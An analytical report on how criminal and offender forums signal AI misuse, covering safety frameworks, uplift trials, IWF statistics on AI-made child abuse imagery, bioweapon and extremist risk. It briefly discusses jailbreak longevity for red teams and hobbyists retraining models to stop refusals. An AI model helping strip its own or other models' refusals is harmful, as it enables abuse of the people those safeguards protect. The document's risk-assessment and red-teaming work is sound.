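AI companies use test results to decide which safeguards a model needs, as OpenAI does under its *Preparedness Framework*. In the April 2025 version, a model reached the "Critical" level for hacking if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level, and Constantin reports that AISI's results supported the rating for both Astra models. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both findings can be right, because "hardened" can mean anything from a network that follows good practice to one that almost nobody can enter.

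Under the same version of the framework, OpenAI would track a danger only if, among other conditions, existing tools could not already produce the same outcome at the same scale and cost. Forum evidence is directly relevant to this condition because it shows what offenders can already buy. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to map the most likely and serious threats, including who might carry them out and which abilities they lacked.

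Companies can sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to gather information beyond tests of their own model, for example from open-source intelligence, incident databases and interviews with experts. For monitoring after release, the code suggests watching public forums, known malware and code repositories for patterns of use. It also says that testers should match the skill and effort of realistic misusers.

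These methods are examples to choose from, so a signatory could comply without reading any forums. A signatory that reads them could still rely on raw post counts, which would make its risk assessment look better informed than it was. The code would be more useful if it called for companies to explain how they collected the posts and what evidence would change a safety decision.

Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies and threat-intelligence teams build a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. The database could help outsiders check whether the misuse companies see leads to real attacks, though the links would only be correlations.

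### How forum findings could improve a test

Every test of misuse depends on a threat model, an account of who might attack, what they want and what stands in their way. Forum research could make these accounts more realistic and help researchers choose a better comparison group. A trial usually compares people who have AI with people who have only the ordinary internet. Suppose 28% succeed with AI and 10% without it. If 25% could succeed with a kit that forum members already sell, the uplift for someone who can buy the kit is 3 percentage points, not 18. Researchers can't hand out criminal kits, but they could give the comparison group legitimate security-testing tools that do similar jobs.

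Forum posts could also help researchers choose which tasks to test. Hughes and colleagues argue that coding is a fairly marginal skill in cybercrime, and that administration, logistics and business sense matter more. A test based on their findings might measure how many simulated customers one person can manage with an AI agent, or how much human work a service needs to keep running. For fraud schemes that earn very little from each attempt, researchers could report the cost per success as well as the success rate.

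Forum members' complaints about short-lived jailbreaks suggest that a red team should record whether each jailbreak works, how long it lasts, and how much it costs to replace. The team could repeat the test with the open-weight models that members recommend.

But tests based only on forum talk would be as delayed as the talk itself. Before 2026, a researcher who followed the forums closely would have tested chatbots on phishing emails and simple scripts, and might never have built Zero Energy. Testing bodies could use forum evidence to match one set of tests to current crime, and keep another set for abilities no criminal has yet shown. If a model suddenly improves on the second set, they could watch the forums for changes in the tools, services or prices that should change first if offenders begin to use the new ability.

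## Image abuse, biological weapons and extremist channels

Most research on forum talk about AI concerns hacking and fraud, where a post usually only describes a tool or a crime. On forums for child sexual abuse imagery, a post can contain the harmful product, but people who want a biological weapon have good reason not to post at all.

### Abuse imagery on offender forums

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK organisation that finds and removes child sexual abuse imagery, first came across AI-made examples in spring 2023. By June it had confirmed such images at seven addresses on the open web. The IWF's *‘Worst nightmares’ come true* (2023) covers a single dark web forum that September, where analysts assessed 11,108 AI images and judged that 2,978 broke UK law. About 86% of the illegal images were realistic enough for the law to treat them like real photographs.

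The analysts returned to the same forum in March and April 2024. The number of illegal images posted in a month had grown only modestly, to just over 3,500, but members had also posted nine deepfake videos, which are existing videos altered with AI, up from none the previous October. The IWF predicted in *AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse a ‘stark vision of the future’* (July 2024) that AI videos would soon become more lifelike, as still images had.

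That happened within a year. The IWF recorded 1,286 AI videos of child sexual abuse on webpages in the first half of 2025, up from two in the same period of 2024, and most were realistic enough for UK law to treat them as real footage, according to The Japan Times (2025). IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) counts 3,443 videos in all of 2025, up from 13 in 2024. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 illegal AI still images in those six months, 40% more than in all of 2025.

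In *Harm without limits* (2026), the IWF says its earlier forecasts have come true. The video forecast had no date, but its direction was clear and the outcome was easy to check. Someone who followed only ordinary video generators might have predicted the same thing. The forum added evidence that offenders would use the technology while it was still crude, which was useful because criminals have ignored many techniques that worked in laboratories.

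Counting forum posts about AI would have given a poorer forecast than the first nine videos did. Kokolaki and Fragopoulou (2025), in *Unveiling AI's Threats to Child Protection*, searched a database of text, but not images, from offender forums. They found 1,325 posts about AI in 2022, 9,204 in 2023 and 15,425 in 2024. Posts rose by 68% in 2024, but the number of forums also rose from ten to 14, so the average per forum grew by only about 20%. In the same year, the number of reports in which the IWF confirmed AI abuse imagery rose by 380%.

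The 2022 posts came before the IWF's first sighting, but the researchers didn't publish their counts until 2025, too late to serve as a warning. The posts also may not have come before the images themselves. Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual exploitation, found that photorealistic AI images made up less than 1% of the files in a sample of offender communities in 2023, but that their share had been rising since August 2022.

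Kokolaki and Fragopoulou also compared the forums with reports to SafeLine, the Greek hotline for illegal online content. Of 148 confirmed reports from June to November 2024, 90 involved three web domains that members of one forum mentioned when discussing AI imagery. This suggests that the forum and the open web were closely connected. The overlap doesn't measure lead time, because the researchers searched posts from all of 2024 and didn't test whether the posts came before the reports. A popular file-hosting site could also appear in both the posts and the reports by coincidence.

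### Why the signal was strong

An illegal image on the abuse forum proved that someone could make it and had done so. The IWF's analysts therefore didn't have to judge whether posters were telling the truth, as readers of hacking forums do. It also meant that the forum showed the first harm as it happened, and gave early warning only of later developments such as the spread of AI video.

Members also lost little by showing what they could do, because posting an image didn't stop them from making more, whereas an attacker who reveals a zero-day may soon be unable to use it. Uplift was easier to judge too, because hardly anyone could have produced thousands of photorealistic images a month with older editing tools.

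Experts still had to assess the images, since only 27% of those the analysts examined were illegal. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, apply that percentage to the more than 20,000 AI images on the forum that month, which would give about 5,400 illegal images, nearly twice the number the IWF had confirmed.

People also disagree about how much harm an image does when it depicts no real child. Pfefferkorn (2024) explains in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* that the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on such "virtual" imagery in 2002, partly because making it involves no abuse. US law can still punish it if it is obscene. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reply that offenders use AI to depict real children and to blackmail them, and that the imagery may draw some people into offending. The forum counts are good evidence of how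 much imagery offenders make and share, but they can't show whether it leads to more abuse in person.

Official statistics were sometimes more misleading than the forums. In July 2025 The New York Times reported that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US tipline, had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon had sent 380,000 of them, and that none of Amazon's reports involved AI-made imagery. Amazon had been scanning its AI training data and reporting apparent matches with known abuse images. The reporting form had a single box for "Generative AI", so these reports looked the same as reports of AI-made images.

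The misunderstanding lasted six months and appeared in a press release for a Senate bill. Amazon later concluded that 99.60% of the roughly 1.1 million such reports it sent in 2025 were false positives. A researcher who checked forum warnings against the tipline's total would have thought the forums had missed an enormous surge. The other reports for 2025 do include real misuse. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists more than 7,000 reports of people making or possessing AI abuse imagery and more than 30,000 of people trying to make it by uploading a file and writing instructions.

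Laboratory tests could not easily replace the forum evidence, because a tester who got a model to produce an illegal image might be committing a crime. The UK government has since moved to let designated bodies such as the IWF test models.

The forum evidence also exposed a gap in UK law. In July 2024 the IWF pointed out that offenders could legally make AI models designed to produce abuse imagery. The government announced a new offence in February 2025, and adapting or distributing such models was illegal by October 2026. The IWF was campaigning for stronger controls at the time, so its findings probably contributed to the change, though other evidence may have too.

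### Hobbyists who adapt open-weight models

Many people modify open-weight models as a hobby. Hughes and colleagues describe communities that share prompts and ways of retraining a model on an ordinary computer. For example, members can teach an image model a new art style or a fictional character.

These communities can reveal a capability before crime forums do, because skilled people openly publish and compare their results. In June 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn published *Generative ML and CSAM*, which describes how hobbyists had made AI-generated adult images increasingly realistic. The researchers expected images indistinguishable from photographs to be common very soon. Three months later, most of the illegal AI images that the IWF found on the dark web forum were realistic enough to count as photographs in law.

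That forecast gave early warning of better images, but not of the first abuse, because offenders were already using the same models. Kokolaki and Fragopoulou cite an IWF finding that more than 1,000 images from the forum showed signs of having been made with one freely available model. An analyst could have learned about that model's capabilities without entering an offender forum.

Most of what hobbyists make is lawful, such as art, pictures of fictional characters and adult images of people who don't exist. Ó Ciardha and colleagues, who consider AI abuse imagery a serious danger, accept that many uses of these retraining methods are innocuous. Some hobbyists break the law, for example by making sexual images of real people where that is illegal. But membership of a hobbyist community is very weak evidence that someone is an offender, and a count of members or new models mostly measures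 how popular the hobby is.

Analysts can learn more by tracking what the tools can do than by watching their users. They could record how realistic the results are, how much skill the tools require and whether the tools run on a home computer. If a beginner can now do in an afternoon what once took an expert a week, offenders will probably benefit even if no hobbyist ever mentions crime.

Hobbyists adapt text models too, sometimes to stop them refusing requests. Members of the crime forums that Hughes and colleagues studied were often disappointed with these models. Anyone can see at a glance whether an image is good enough, but a program written with a text model still has to run, and a fraud planned with one still has to make money. An advance in hobbyists' image models is therefore stronger evidence of imminent misuse than a similar advance in their text models.

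Hobbyist communities give no warning when an ordinary product can cause the harm without modification. In early 2026 people used the image generator in Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. Nobody had to modify the model, so there was no earlier hobbyist activity for analysts to observe. Hughes and colleagues contrast this case with harms that require specialist work.

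### Biological and chemical weapons

Serious attempts to use chemical and biological weapons have been rare and secret. Members of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin in the sect's own facilities and released it on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI concluded that a government scientist had sent them. Criminals post on forums mainly to find customers, reviews and advice from strangers, and neither the sect nor the scientist needed these.

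Today a capable attacker would risk discovery by posting about biological weapons and gain little. Most people who discuss these weapons online are probably curious, boastful or reacting to the news, and some may be undercover police. The large forum studies by Hughes and colleagues and by Dupont and colleagues covered cybercrime, so the absence of biological weapons from their findings is not evidence that nobody is interested.

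A weak warning can still justify action when one successful attack could kill thousands. Suppose that one suspicious group in 1,000 is planning an attack, and that a certain kind of post is four times as likely to come from a real plotter as from anyone else. Such a post raises the probability of a real plot from 0.1% to about 0.4%, so about 249 of every 250 alarms would be false. But a 0.4% chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people is an expected loss of 40 lives. A discreet check would be worthwhile, but a public announcement that AI had armed terrorists would almost certainly be wrong.

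There are too few cases to measure that fourfold difference in practice. The lack of attacks is also weak evidence that the risk is low, and a lack of forum discussion is even weaker evidence. After ten years without an attack, the yearly chance of one could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Contagious diseases make this problem worse. A chemical weapon can do only as much damage as the attacker's supply allows, but a disease could spread far beyond the original target. Analysts can't wait to learn from a series of small attacks which posts matter, as they can with fraud.

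Laboratory tests (including the biology trials), AI companies' misuse data and suppliers who notice unusual orders are better sources of warning than forum talk, because they don't depend on attackers talking in public.

Publishing a detailed account of what plotters are discussing could give other people ideas, so analysts may have to warn the authorities privately. Private warnings are harder to check, so a government that relies on them should keep its own record of how many turned out to be right.

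### Extremist channels

Extremists use AI to make propaganda and to plan attacks. Propaganda has to reach people, so at least some of it appears where researchers can find it. Planning an attack, like developing a weapon, requires secrecy because publicity could ruin it.

*How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) presents the informed expectations of people who work on online safety, not measurements of what extremists have done. The participants thought violent extremists could use AI to make entertaining content with wide appeal, then direct viewers to more extreme communities. The content itself might break no rules, and extremists often write propaganda in coded language, which makes it hard for moderators to judge. The participants also thought AI could help with, or disrupt, most of extremists' other tasks, including recruitment, fundraising and planning attacks.

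*The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces* (2025) is a case study of AI images on /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous site 4chan. It recommends comparing larger samples from several platforms and following the same platform over time. A study of one board can show that people there post AI images, but showing whether such images come before an increase in recruitment or violence requires data over a longer period.

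The evidence on AI in extremist channels is much thinner than the evidence on abuse imagery, and these two works are useful mainly for understanding propaganda. They give no basis for estimating how many extremists have asked AI for help with weapons, or for judging whether any got useful help.

Counting propaganda posts and weapons questions together can hide a rise in weapons questions, which is the more dangerous change. A channel might have 200 AI propaganda posts and two questions about weapons in a month. If propaganda rises to 1,000 posts and the number of weapons questions stays the same, the total rises by almost 400%. If weapons questions rise from two to eight and propaganda stays the same, the total rises by only 3%, and an analyst who tracked only the total would probably miss the change.

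Even a separate count of weapons questions would probably include some from boasters and undercover officers. Skill at making propaganda is also weak evidence of the ability to carry out an attack. Signs that a person had moved beyond talk, such as trying to buy materials, would be stronger evidence, but investigators are more likely to learn of them from suppliers or private messages than from a public channel.

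### When talk is informative

Forum talk is most useful for harms with five features. The first is many actors, because somebody is likely to talk even if most people keep quiet. If each user of a method has a 1% chance of describing it publicly, at least one of 1,000 users will almost certainly do so, but the chance is only about 5% with five users. The second is repeated acts, which let analysts compare one month with another and learn from their mistakes. The third is a market, where sellers have to advertise and buyers have a reason to complain. The fourth is visible products, which analysts can check directly. The fifth is a low risk from disclosure, so that people can talk without being arrested or losing their advantage.

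The table gives a rough judgement for several kinds of harm.

| Harm | Many actors | Repeated acts | Market | Visible product | Low cost of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI abuse imagery | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Fraud and spam | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Zero-day attacks | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Extremist propaganda | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
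| Biological weapons | No | No | No | No | No |

Forum talk seems to be a useful warning of uplift mainly when outsiders can see the product. Abuse-imagery forums gave a strong signal, even though their users risked prison, because analysts could examine what was posted. Criminal chatbots had many sellers and a busy market, but the adverts were weak evidence of uplift because outsiders couldn't quickly check the product.

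Forum talk is most informative about common, repeated harms, but these also tend to produce other evidence, such as complaints from victims and reports to hotlines. In *Public exposure to ‘chilling’ AI child sexual abuse images and videos increases*, the IWF reported that 99% of the AI abuse material it had recently confirmed was on publicly accessible parts of the internet, and that members of the public had made 78% of the reports. For such harms, forums can provide earlier evidence and more detail about methods. Forums are least likely to warn of a rare catastrophe, for which analysts have few other records and most need a warning.

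A harm can also lose one of these features over time. The IWF's analysts can now identify some images as AI-generated only because they know the victims and know that the pictured event never happened. As the technology improves, they may mistake more AI images for photographs, so their counts could level off even as offenders make more.
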